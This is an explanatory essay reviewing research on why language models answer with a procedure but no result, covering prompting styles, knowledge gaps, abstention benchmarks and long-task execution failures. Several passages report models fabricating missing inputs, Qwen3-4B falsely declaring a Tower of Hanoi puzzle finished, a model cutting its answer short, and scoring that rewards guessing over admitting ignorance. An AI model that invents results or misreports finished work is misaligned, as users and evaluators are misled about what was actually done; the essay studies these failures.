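### Strategies that the model carried out badly

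*Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested OpenAI's models on 150 short problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. It examined single replies, with no second prompt to extract an answer. In one problem, a colony of bats doubles in size every day and takes 60 days to fill a cave. The tempting answer for when the cave was half full is 30 days, but the right answer is 59, because the colony doubles on the last day.

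GPT-3-davinci-003, a model from just before ChatGPT, normally replied with a few words and gave the wrong answer the problem was designed to elicit. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem", it wrote out its reasoning every time. That request is narrower than "think step by step" because it asks for a particular method.

| Type of reply | Without the added sentence | With it |
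|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 28% |
| The tempting wrong answer | 80% | 29% |
| Any other failure ("atypical") | 15% | 43% |

The sentence made the model work out a strategy, which helped with some problems. More often, according to Hagendorff and colleagues, the strategy was poorly conceived or the model carried it out badly. So a model can produce a method when asked for one and still not get the right result.

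It is unclear how many of these replies had no result. The "atypical" group includes every wrong answer except the tempting one, as well as evasive replies and replies that showed the model hadn't understood the problem. The researchers read every reply themselves, so they could have counted the ones that stopped at a strategy, but their categories don't separate those replies from the rest. The description of a strategy "executed" badly suggests that most of these replies reached an answer.

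ChatGPT already wrote out reasoning in 97% of its replies without being asked, and GPT-4 did so in 85%. GPT-4 solved 95% of the problems, and still solved 88% when told to give the shortest possible answer with no explanation. By 2023, then, these models needed much less prompting to reason, and they could often answer correctly without written steps.

### What the phrase does in newer models

*Semantic Deception* (2025) contrasts GPT-4o with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o can reason in steps when asked, but it does so as part of its reply. The reasoning models produce their reasoning first, as a separate text, even without a request to think step by step.

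Lennart Meincke and colleagues at Wharton tested the request to "think step by step" in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025). With it, reasoning models took longer to reply and were little or no more accurate. Many of the other recent models also reasoned in steps without being asked, and the request made little difference to them.

Worked examples have also become less useful. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that the traditional examples did little for current open models, possibly because their reasoning was simpler than what the models could produce alone. Leaving them out may make missing answers more common, because the examples also showed the model how to finish. A developer who drops them to save space should keep an instruction to state the result.

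Asking for steps may now hinder some models. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) argues that models trained for reasoning write complete solutions when given only the problem, and that a prescribed structure may interfere with this. General-purpose models often still benefit from being told to reason. The tests used medium-sized models on maths problems, where success means a correct final answer, so they don't show whether the interference ever causes a model to leave out the result.

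Ni and colleagues gave models that weren't using a built-in reasoning mode detailed instructions for writing each step. They asked models that were using one only for an answer between two tags. The researchers had found that they couldn't make these models separate their reasoning into neat steps, but they could still specify where the result should go.

If a reasoning model replies with steps but no result, it might never have reached the result, or it might have reached it in its reasoning and left it out of the reply, perhaps because it treated the request for steps as a request for an explanation. R1's reasoning is visible, so a tester could look for the missing answer there. OpenAI hides o1's reasoning, so a user who gets only steps from it can't tell which happened.

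## What does a model do when it lacks the knowledge a task needs?

A model may reply without a result because it lacks a fact or figure that the task needs. With this knowledge gap, it can fabricate an answer, abstain, or describe how someone else could find one. The gap could therefore lead to a procedure-only response by itself, or it could make a role or a request for steps more likely to produce one.

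### Three kinds of gap

A model may lack the knowledge a task needs because it never learned a fact, the user left an input out of the prompt, or the task depends on live data that the model can't reach. The examples below are invented.

| Gap | Request | Fabrication | Abstention | Procedure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never learned | "In what year did Tarnbeck Bridge open?" | "1934." | "I don't know when it opened." | "Check the minutes of the highways committee." |
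| Input missing from the prompt | "The toll is £3 for a car and £5 for a lorry. How much did the bridge collect from 14 cars and this morning's lorries?" | "£72." | "I can't work it out without the number of lorries." | "Multiply each toll by the number of vehicles, then add the two amounts." |
| Live data out of reach | "How long is the queue at the bridge right now?" | "About ten minutes." | "I have no access to live traffic data." | "Look at the traffic page on the operator's website." |

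Fabrication is the worst reply in all three cases, but the best reply varies. The user can probably supply the number of lorries, so the model should ask for it. Giving the method also helps, because the user can finish the sum. *AbstentionBench* has a similar example in which a vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog. "Multiply her weight in kilograms by 5 mg" would help an owner who knows the weight, while an invented dose could harm the dog. The user can't supply the year the bridge opened or the length of the queue, so the best reply to those questions is to abstain and tell the user how to find the answer.

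When a task needs live data, a fabricated answer may once have been true. A model that gives last year's toll as today's has a basis for the figure but not for presenting it as current.

Some apparent gaps come from the wording of the prompt. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a model as knowing a fact under a given wording if the model gives the right answer a probability above a chosen threshold. Some facts pass under every wording tested, some only under certain wordings, and some under none. Only the last group is a real gap. When Gemini 2.5 Flash refused science questions because it had the wrong expert role, the facts were in the second group. A tester therefore has to ask each question several ways, without a role, before concluding that the model doesn't know the answer.

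### How a prompt and a gap could combine

One hypothesis is that the two causes work together. A role or a request for steps makes a reply more likely to open as a procedure. Missing knowledge spreads the probability that would have gone to one answer over many candidates. The procedure can then become the most likely single reply, even though answers as a group are still more likely.

The numbers below are invented. Where the model lacks the fact, fifty guesses are equally likely. In every row, the remaining 10% is spread thinly over other kinds of reply.

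| Prompt | Fact | All answers together | Most likely single answer | Procedural opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Known | 89% | 84% | 1% |
| Plain | Unknown | 89% | 1.8% | 1% |
| With a role or steps | Known | 60% | 55% | 30% |
| With a role or steps | Unknown | 60% | 1.2% | 30% |

A model that always chose the most likely option would give a procedure only in the last row, which has both the prompt and the knowledge gap. There, the procedural opening is 25 times as likely as any one guess.

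However, chat systems often use sampling, which means they choose at random in proportion to the probabilities. The model in the last row would then still guess 60% of the time and give a procedure 30% of the time, the same rates as when it knows the fact. Lacking the fact would make its answers worse but wouldn't make procedures more common.

The example also treats each reply as a single option, but a model writes one token at a time. If all fifty guesses began "Tarnbeck Bridge opened in", that opening would have a probability of 60%, against 30% for an opening such as "To find the date". Even a model that always took the most likely next token would begin with "Tarnbeck Bridge opened in", and it would then have to name one of the fifty years. The mechanism works as described only if the guesses differ from the first word onward, as they would if each reply were a bare year.

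A second version of the hypothesis avoids this problem. Suppose training has taught the model to detect a gap in its knowledge and make all answers less likely, so that their total probability falls from 60% to 20%. Some other kind of reply must then become more likely, which might be "I don't know" after a plain prompt, or a procedure after a prompt that assigns an advisory role or asks for steps. This version would work with sampling too, but only in models that detect gaps and make answers less likely as a result.

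### Why a model might know the method but not the fact

Both versions require that a model can describe how to find something it doesn't know. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) offer some support for this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths questions to each of two models made by Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of each reply.

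For most types of maths question, a document that influenced one reply tended to influence replies to other questions of the same type, even though the numbers differed. Documents that explained how to calculate the slope of a line, in a formula or in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. Replies to different factual questions mostly relied on different documents, which often contained the answer. For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of factual questions but only 7.4% of maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero.

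One fact the larger model got right was the year the Beinecke Library opened, and the question about it is much like the bridge question. A model can learn a date like this only from documents that mention it, but it can learn how historians date buildings from documents about thousands of other buildings. It could therefore know the method well without knowing the year.

That last inference goes beyond what Ruis and colleagues tested. Their procedures were calculations, not research methods such as searching an archive, and they sampled only a small part of the training data. They also chose types of maths question that the models could usually solve. The prompt in their published example includes "Think step-by-step", and the model works through the steps to the answer. The study suggests that methods and facts come from different parts of the training data, but not that models tend to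 describe methods instead of using them.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why rare facts lead to errors. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. This applies to models that still reproduce the statistics of their training text, and later training can change how they respond.

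"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports a test that fits the idea that a gap in knowledge spreads probability over many candidate answers. The test asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for co-author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The different dates suggest that the model did not strongly favour any one date, although three attempts is a very small sample. The model also guessed every time, as sampling would predict. The prompt asked for only a day and month, which left little room to describe a procedure instead.

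### What training rewards

The second version of the hypothesis depends on training, and Kalai and colleagues argue that much of that training instead teaches models to guess. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with a one-in-fifty chance of being right is then worth 0.02 points on average, while "I don't know" is worth zero. Training models to do well on such tests will therefore produce models that guess. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

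A response that gives a procedure but no result would also score zero on most of these tests, so the same pressure should make such responses rarer. Kalai and colleagues suggest deducting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the prompt. With a one-point penalty, the one-in-fifty guess would score −0.96 on average, so the model would do better to abstain.

The one exception among the ten was WildBench, which has a model score replies from 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues note that under its grading guide, "I don't know" may score lower than a reply that is fair overall but contains made-up facts. A confidently worded procedure might score higher than both, because it looks helpful and contains no false date. This kind of scoring could therefore encourage procedure-only responses, but Kalai and colleagues didn't test this.

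Developers can teach a model to withhold answers, as Microsoft did with Phi-4, a small model from late 2024. Before this training, Phi-4 almost never responded that it didn't know an answer. The developers tested it on a set of trivia questions, asking each one several times to see how often it was right. Where it was usually wrong, they trained it on refusals written by GPT-4o. They instructed GPT-4o to imagine being a model that didn't know the answer, couldn't look anything up and wanted to say so. The refusal could include relevant information that the imagined model did know, or simply say that it didn't know the answer.

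After this training, Phi-4 left more of the SimpleQA questions unattempted. The refusals it learned from were abstentions, sometimes with related information, not procedures. But a reply that admits a gap and then offers something useful could become a procedure-only response if the model left out the admission. If a role such as "experienced historian" made the admission less likely without changing the rest, the result would look just like the invented historian's reply about the archives. Nobody seems to have tested whether roles have this effect.

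### When an input is missing

*AbstentionBench* uses more than 35,000 questions to measure how often models abstain when they should. Three of its six categories resemble gaps in knowledge: questions that nobody can answer, questions that lack necessary details, and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. None specifically tests facts that people know but the model never learned, which SimpleQA covers better.

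The 20 models were best at abstaining on questions that nobody can answer. They almost always abstained correctly on one set of these questions, but almost never on a set of medical questions. Larger models were barely better at abstaining than smaller ones. On questions about recent changes, models that gave more correct answers overall tended to abstain less often when they should have.

Training for reasoning made models worse at abstaining. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even on maths and science questions. The researchers had made many of these questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question. The reasoning often included expressions of doubt, but the model then invented the missing details and gave a definite answer. When one of the two was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its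 rate of correct abstention stayed the same or fell. These models date from 2024 and early 2025.

The benchmark defines abstention as any reply that refrains from answering directly, including caveats and partial answers. Its judging model would probably count many responses that only describe a procedure as abstentions. The low abstention rates therefore suggest that such responses were also uncommon, at least on the questions where models did badly.

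Small models can write that information is missing and then continue anyway. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) took a set of maths problems and removed a sentence containing a number from each. The models often wrote something like "we need to know", usually in the first half of the reply, then wrote "let us assume" and calculated with an invented number. In early tests, more than 47% of the text came after the first sign of doubt.

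After reaching "we need to know", the models fabricated the missing input and finished the task instead of abstaining, asking a clarifying question or giving a procedure. Qwen2.5-3B recognised 28.0% of the incomplete problems in one set, even with up to four turns. When the prompt warned that information might be missing, it recognised 81.5%. The warning improved recognition in almost every comparison, but Qwen3-1.7B fell from 90.5% to 86.1% on another set. All four models had 3 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may behave differently.

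### Roles and steps on unanswerable problems

*When Not to Answer* (Saadat, Sogir and colleagues, 2024) compares plain, role and step-by-step prompts on four OpenAI models, using 1,000 pairs of maths problems. Each pair had an ordinary problem and a version made unanswerable, for instance by removing a number or adding an impossible condition. Every problem had five options, including "I Don't Know/None of the above". The basic prompt told the models to choose that option if a question was unclear or lacked information, and to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The role prompt added that the model was a maths expert, and another prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

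The table shows two scores, one for correctly abstaining on unanswerable problems and one for wrongly abstaining on answerable ones. Both multiply the share of abstentions by a confidence factor, so they aren't percentages. A score can rise because the model is more confident, even if it doesn't abstain more often.

| Model | Correct abstention: basic, role, steps | Wrong abstention: basic, role, steps |
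|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.19, 2.37, 3.79 | 0.011, 0.013, 0.145 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 3.01, 3.26, 3.81 | 0.018, 0.044, 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.53, 4.08, 4.07 | 0.01, 0.011, 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.91, 0.53, 3.18 | 0.006, 0.004, 0.01 |

Asking for steps raised both scores in all four models. Accuracy on the two kinds of problem combined rose from 75.6% to 85.6% for GPT-4 but fell from 97.7% to 87.9% for GPT-4o. The expert role had a smaller and less consistent effect, and GPT-4o mini did worse with it on the unanswerable problems.

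This is some of the better evidence that a prompt can change how a model responds to a gap in its knowledge. It also complicates the results from *AbstentionBench*, where training for reasoning reduced abstention. The results may differ because Saadat and colleagues always offered "I don't know" as an option and told the models when to choose it. Without that option, a model that notices a gap might write a procedure or invent the missing input.

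Some of the published reasoning used an assumption in place of missing information. In one problem, Paige has 43 maths problems and 12 science problems for homework and finishes 44 of them at school. The question is how many maths problems are left. The model added 43 and 12, subtracted 44 and answered 11, which is correct only if she finished all the science problems. A model can therefore complete every step and give a result even when an input is missing.

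### Flaws that a model can recognise but doesn't mention

A model that makes up an answer may not have noticed that it lacks the knowledge, or it may have noticed and answered anyway. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026). They collected flawed science questions, with problems such as false premises, contradictions and missing information, and gave 1,000 of them to four models with three different prompts.

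| Share of flawed questions that the model flagged | Asked to answer | Asked to answer, with a hint that there may be issues | Asked whether there is an issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models had knowledge of the flaws but didn't use it when answering. The size of this difference between knowledge and use is uncertain because all 1,000 questions were flawed. A model that answered "yes, there is an issue" every time would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often the models would have objected to sound questions. Only a quarter of the wider collection involved missing information, so much of the evidence concerns other kinds of flaws.

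The researchers read 646 cases in which GPT-4 recognised the flaw in a question when asked about it but missed it when answering. In about 35%, it did some arithmetic without checking whether the situation made sense. In about 25%, it answered the part of the question it could and ignored the rest. In about 12%, it gave a response that only sounded useful, such as a guess, a plausible answer or a broad explanation.

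A reply that gives a broad explanation instead of an answer is similar to one that only describes a procedure. But the category that includes these explanations has only about 78 replies, and some of those are guesses. Its published example also gives a direct answer, that oil exploration is the main use of a type of rock fold. Some replies that answer only part of a question could also contain procedures. GPT-4 is now an old model, and these categories give no reason to think it usually responded with procedures.

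A third option is to state an assumption openly. When asked how many swimming pools a giraffe's drinking water would fill in ten years, one model the researchers trained assumed a pool of 200,000 litres and calculated about 0.91 pools. Ahn and colleagues count this as an error because the question didn't specify the size of the pool. But a user who wanted a rough estimate may find it more helpful than an abstention or a method with no answer, because anyone who knows the real size can correct the calculation.

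### Replies that reach no conclusion

More recent models also differ in how often they leave a question unresolved. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) gave 15 models 90 statistics exam questions, 73 of them multiple-choice. They recorded a "no conclusion" when a model replied without a definite answer. Most of these replies were about an image the model couldn't read or data it didn't have from an earlier question, so they were responses to missing inputs.

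The table shows four of the models on the multiple-choice questions. The answer rates and conditional accuracies are calculated from the published results.

| Model | "No conclusion" | Answer rate | Accuracy on all questions | Conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 16.4% | 83.6% | 64.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 76.7% | 67.1% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4% | 98.6% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
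| Grok 4.3 | 0% | 100% | 78.1% | 78.1% |

GPT-5 also left 4.1% of the questions blank. It gave the fewest answers of the four, but its answers were the most likely to be right. The newer GPT-5.4 answered almost everything and got more questions right overall, but a quarter of its answers were wrong.

Better image reading could explain part of the fall in "no conclusion" replies, since 24 of the questions depended on an image, but it can't fully explain why Grok 4.3 gave none. Seven questions on one exam needed a result from an earlier question that the models hadn't seen, and Grok 4.3 gave a definite answer to all seven. At least four of these were multiple-choice, so it may have ruled out some options, but it lacked the information needed to solve the problems as set.

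A reply that explained how to do the calculation and then stopped would also count as "no conclusion", but McGee and colleagues don't report a separate count of these. Their description suggests that most "no conclusion" replies openly stated what was missing, which makes them abstentions. GPT-5 gave fourteen "no conclusion" replies and Claude 3.7 gave twelve, few enough to read and sort easily.

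### An advisory role with incomplete information

*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026), a small pilot by an independent researcher, is the closest test of how a model in an advisory role handles missing information. Mohammadi told Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, "You are an advisory assistant", and gave them reference material on subjects such as UK immigration. Each user question had three parts, and the material often covered only one or two of them. Each model answered all 30 cases five times.

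An advisory role and a gap in the material were not enough to produce procedures here. Claude made a claim that the material didn't support on 71% of the uncovered parts, and Llama did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added an instruction to answer only from the material and to say if it didn't cover part of the question, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. The models could therefore avoid unsupported claims, but mostly didn't until told to.

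Claude could have given a procedure instead of an answer for at most the remaining 29% of uncovered parts, and Llama for at most 10%. Those figures also include silence, admissions of not knowing, and suggestions to ask someone else, because the scoring counted all of these as correctly withholding an answer. A second, stricter judging model found more unsupported claims in the same replies, which lowered the figures to 15% and 7%. After the added instruction, the models left almost every uncovered part unanswered, but the scoring doesn't show how often they gave advice instead.

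The unsupported claims counted in these figures aren't always fabrications. The material given to the models had gaps, but the models may have learned the immigration rules in training. Mohammadi also wrote many of the cases so that the material hinted at a tempting conclusion about the missing part, which probably raised the rates. Every prompt included the advisory role, so we can't tell what effect the role had.

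### Fabrication as the default

In most of these tests, models that lacked the needed knowledge answered anyway unless the prompt told them not to. This is strong evidence against a simple version of the hypothesis, in which a lack of knowledge regularly makes models describe a procedure instead of answering. The small models that wrote "we need to know" and then made up a number fit this version especially poorly, because they had already started to describe what the task required.

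But much of the evidence comes from maths problems with missing inputs, where inventing a number lets the model finish a familiar calculation. When a question asks for a fact like a date, there is no calculation to finish, and some models do hold back. Claude Opus 4 left most of the SimpleQA Verified questions unattempted, while Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted almost all of them. If the second version of the hypothesis is right, a historian role should make Claude Opus 4 describe procedures much more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

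The same procedure could be better or worse than the reply it replaced. If the model would otherwise have made up the year 1934, directions to the archive are better. If it would have said "I don't know", the user has gained directions but lost a clear warning. If it knew the year, the role has kept the user from getting the answer. We can distinguish these cases only by comparing the procedure with replies to the plain question. Even then, a model that has all the facts may fail because it can't carry out the steps.

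## Can a model describe a procedure it cannot carry out?

A model may have every fact it needs and still return no result, because stating a method can be easier than carrying it out. The instruction "Multiply the two numbers" is the same length whether the numbers have two digits or twenty, but the multiplication takes many more steps with twenty. If this explains why models sometimes give only a procedure, they should do so even when the prompt contains all the facts, more often as the work gets longer, and less often when they have a calculator.

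### Explaining a rule and breaking it

*Comprehension Without Competence* (Zhang, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 and gave the difference as 0.21. When asked how to compare decimals, it gave the correct rule, which is to line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. It used 9.9 and 9.11 as its example and put them in the right order. GPT-4o also got the comparison wrong but explained the rule correctly.

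Claude could therefore carry out the procedure, at least when it wrote out the comparison. When asked the question directly, it gave a wrong answer without carrying out the procedure or describing it.

Zhang argues that models can state a rule without being able to apply it because they learn only to predict the next token. Text about how to multiply and text that contains multiplications would then become separate, unconnected patterns. To look for this separation, Zhang wrote 250 arithmetic problems in three forms: an instruction, an equation and a sentence containing the result. In the internal representations of LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, the equations and the worded results were closer to each other than either was to the instructions.

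These distances are weak evidence for the theory because they may simply reflect what the texts say. In the published example, the equation and the worded result both state that 56 times 76 is 4,256, while the instruction is about splitting one number into parts. Zhang also doesn't show that a larger distance leads to more errors, and predicts the same separation in reasoning models without testing them.

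### A procedure with nothing missing

Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) measured execution more directly in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*. Each prompt contains a numbered arithmetic procedure and two starting numbers. For example, step 1 might add the two numbers, and step 2 might subtract one of them from the total. The model has to follow the steps and return the last value, which a short program also calculates for comparison. The researchers gave 55,000 of these problems, with 5 to 95 steps, to 15 open models without tools.

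In this design, the prompt supplies the facts, inputs and method, so the model needs only basic arithmetic. Any failure must come from doing the sums, keeping track of earlier values or presenting the result.

Average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95 steps. The share of replies in which software could find an answer fell by about 25 percentage points. Since accuracy fell by 43 points, wrong answers must have increased by about 18 points. Many models also wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained. The share of replies with a detectable answer fell most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, by 60.8 points, and fell by 12.1 points for Kimi K2.5, the largest model in the test.

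A model can therefore fail to give an answer even when it has all the information. But Panda and colleagues don't separate responses that only describe the procedure from those that stop partway through the arithmetic.

The prompt's wording may have added to the losses. It required models to show every intermediate step, but also required the output to contain only the answer between two tags. The software ignored answers without the tags, so a correct total in the wrong format counted as missing.

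Some of the arithmetic was also very hard, with results in the multiplication problems reaching 10<sup>190</sup>. Accuracy was almost 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. Keeping track of values was a separate difficulty. When steps could use values from up to seven steps back, accuracy was about 24 points lower than when they used only the most recent value.

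In one published reply, Mistral 7B carried out the procedure but didn't use the result, which is the opposite of the expected failure. It began by giving 12 as the answer, then worked through all five steps and correctly reached 8, but finished by giving 12 again.

### The dispute over long puzzles

A similar question caused a public argument in 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles including the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as needed and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

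Shojaee and colleagues at Apple asked models for the full list of moves that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference on this puzzle or on a second one about swapping checkers. The researchers concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps, even when they didn't have to work out the steps themselves.

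Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the models were cutting long answers short. When someone else repeated the test, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". This is close to a procedure-only response, because it leaves the user to continue the pattern. Lawsen also asked several models for a Lua program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials.

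Lawsen took the programs as proof that the models could reason about the puzzle. But a program only states the method. A model could write a perfect program and still make mistakes when working through the moves itself, so this test doesn't refute the claim about execution.

The length of the answer can't be the whole explanation either. Lawsen estimates that a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, but acknowledges that most models failed before nine. He attributes this to models misjudging how much space they have. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first mistakes occurred around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and usually within the first 100 moves with ten. An attempt to save space doesn't explain wrong moves that early.

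Lawsen was right about another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet the original study marked models as failing it. The revised analysis uses fewer than six pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each request starting from the position the last one had reached. No single reply had to be long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. It had to find the moves as well as list them, so its errors could have come from planning or execution. The model also solved solvable river puzzles with 100 pairs, which took up to 200 moves, so long answers don't always cause failure.

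None of these scores shows how often a model explained the method and stopped. Shojaee and colleagues analysed only replies in the requested format, which included a list of moves, so they may have excluded replies that only explained the method.

### When the plan is in the prompt too

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers, followed by a list of some of those words. The model has to look up their numbers and keep a running total.

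Small error rates matter a lot in long tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting all *t* steps right is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>. That chance falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 steps if *p* is 99% and 693 if it is 99.9%. In practice, *p* also fell during the task. Models made more errors when their earlier replies contained errors, although Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not.

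Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one reply. With reasoning, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps at an accuracy of at least 80%, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Because the point at which execution fails varies so much between models, a collapse at eight disks in early 2025 is weak evidence of the limits of newer ones.

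When a model fails to carry out a procedure, it may make up the result. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, and continued. The puzzle needs 127 moves, but at move 63 the model output that all the disks were in place. Models usually fill gaps in their knowledge in a similar way, by fabricating an answer.

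A failed attempt also doesn't always mean that the model couldn't do the task. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, studied wrong maths solutions that often still looked like orderly steps. They cut these solutions off partway and added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" About 15% of the new continuations reached the right answer. Some would have done so without the phrase, because the model got another try, but very few recovered through another try alone when the cut came near the end.

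The gap between plan and execution also appears outside puzzles. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) gave plans written by people to a model that operates websites. The model completed only 38.5% of them. Its failures included repeated actions and invented links, so it was attempting the tasks rather than just describing them.

### Do models lack facts or methods?

Execution is only one possible obstacle. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (Wu, Sachan and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of hint on hard maths, science and coding problems. For each problem, GPT-5.2 wrote one paragraph of relevant facts, such as definitions and theorems, and another on how to approach that type of problem. Neither was supposed to reveal the answer or any intermediate results. The table shows how much each hint raised average accuracy across the three subjects.

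| Model | Factual hint | Procedural hint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 points | 11.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 8.9 points | 10.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 6.8 points | 10.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 points | 12.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning version | 1.9 points | 2.8 points |

The procedural hint did better on average for every model, but mostly by a point or two. It was better in 14 of the 18 comparisons within a single subject. On the maths test, which has only 30 problems, both hints slightly lowered the accuracy of the largest reasoning model.

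A hint about method would help little if a model already had the right method and only had trouble carrying it out. These gains therefore suggest that models often lack a suitable approach, or have one but don't use it. The two hints overlap, though, since naming the relevant theorem also suggests how to use it.

The Tower of Hanoi gave a different result because finding the method wasn't the main obstacle there. Neither task is much like the question about Tarnbeck Bridge, where the method is obvious but the model lacks a date. The kind of help that works depends on the task, so a user has to test it on the request that failed.

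### What code tools change

A tool that runs code can let a model carry out many of the procedures it could otherwise only describe. Such a tool would have run the Lua programs in Lawsen's test and given the user the full list of moves. The model still has to write a correct program, but the program keeps track of the thousands of positions.

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately left tools out. They compare their test to a maths exam that makes students integrate by hand to show whether they understand. This makes sense for studying reasoning, but a user who needs the result has no reason to forbid software. Leaving tools out also means that neither their scores nor those of Panda and colleagues are estimates of how often a system with a code tool would fail.

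Tools don't solve every problem with execution. Sinha and colleagues note that some reasoning is hard to turn into a program. A calculator can't help a model decide, for example, which of two conflicting records of a bridge's opening to trust. They also note that a model must execute steps reliably even to call the right tools.

### Finding the missing part

Suppose a user asks: "The council borrowed £20,000 to build Tarnbeck Bridge and repaid it with compound interest in one payment after 15 years. How much did it pay?" The model replies: "Find the annual rate, compound it over the term and apply it to the loan." The model may lack the rate, the exact method or the ability to do the calculation. The user can test these in turn by supplying the rate, then adding the method, then adding help with the calculation.

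| Addition | What it suggests if the correct amount now appears |
|---|---|
| The missing fact: "The rate was 4% a year." | The model lacked an input. |
| The method: "Multiply £20,000 by 1.04 fifteen times." | The model didn't know the method or didn't choose it. |
| A working calculator | The model couldn't do the calculation reliably. |

The correct amount is £36,018.87. After adding the rate, and again after adding a calculator, the user should record separately whether the model gives an amount and whether that amount is right. If the model stops describing the procedure and gives a wrong amount once it has the rate, then gives the right amount once it has the calculator, it had both lacked the rate and made an arithmetic error.

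The order matters because a calculator can't supply a missing rate. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, since earlier replies can influence later ones. The user should also repeat the original question several times, in case the first reply was due to chance, and add an irrelevant sentence to check whether any change to the prompt would have the same effect.

If the model gets the right answer with the calculator, the user can take the calculator away and ask the model to write out the balance after each year. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar check on puzzles, giving the model the best strategy and asking for both the move and the resulting position at every step. A grader can then tell whether the model chose the wrong operation or carried out the right one incorrectly.

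If the model has the rate, the method and a working calculator but still only describes the procedure, it has everything it needs, and the wording of the prompt is the most likely cause. If supplying the rate alone restores the answer, the role could still have contributed, because without the role the model might have said "I don't know the rate" instead of describing the procedure.

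## Does the failure occur without these prompts?

Models sometimes give directions for a task instead of doing it even when the user hasn't assigned a role or asked for steps. Any test of the two prompt patterns therefore needs a version of each request that uses neither, or the tester may blame the patterns for failures that would have happened anyway.

### GPT-4's "laziness"

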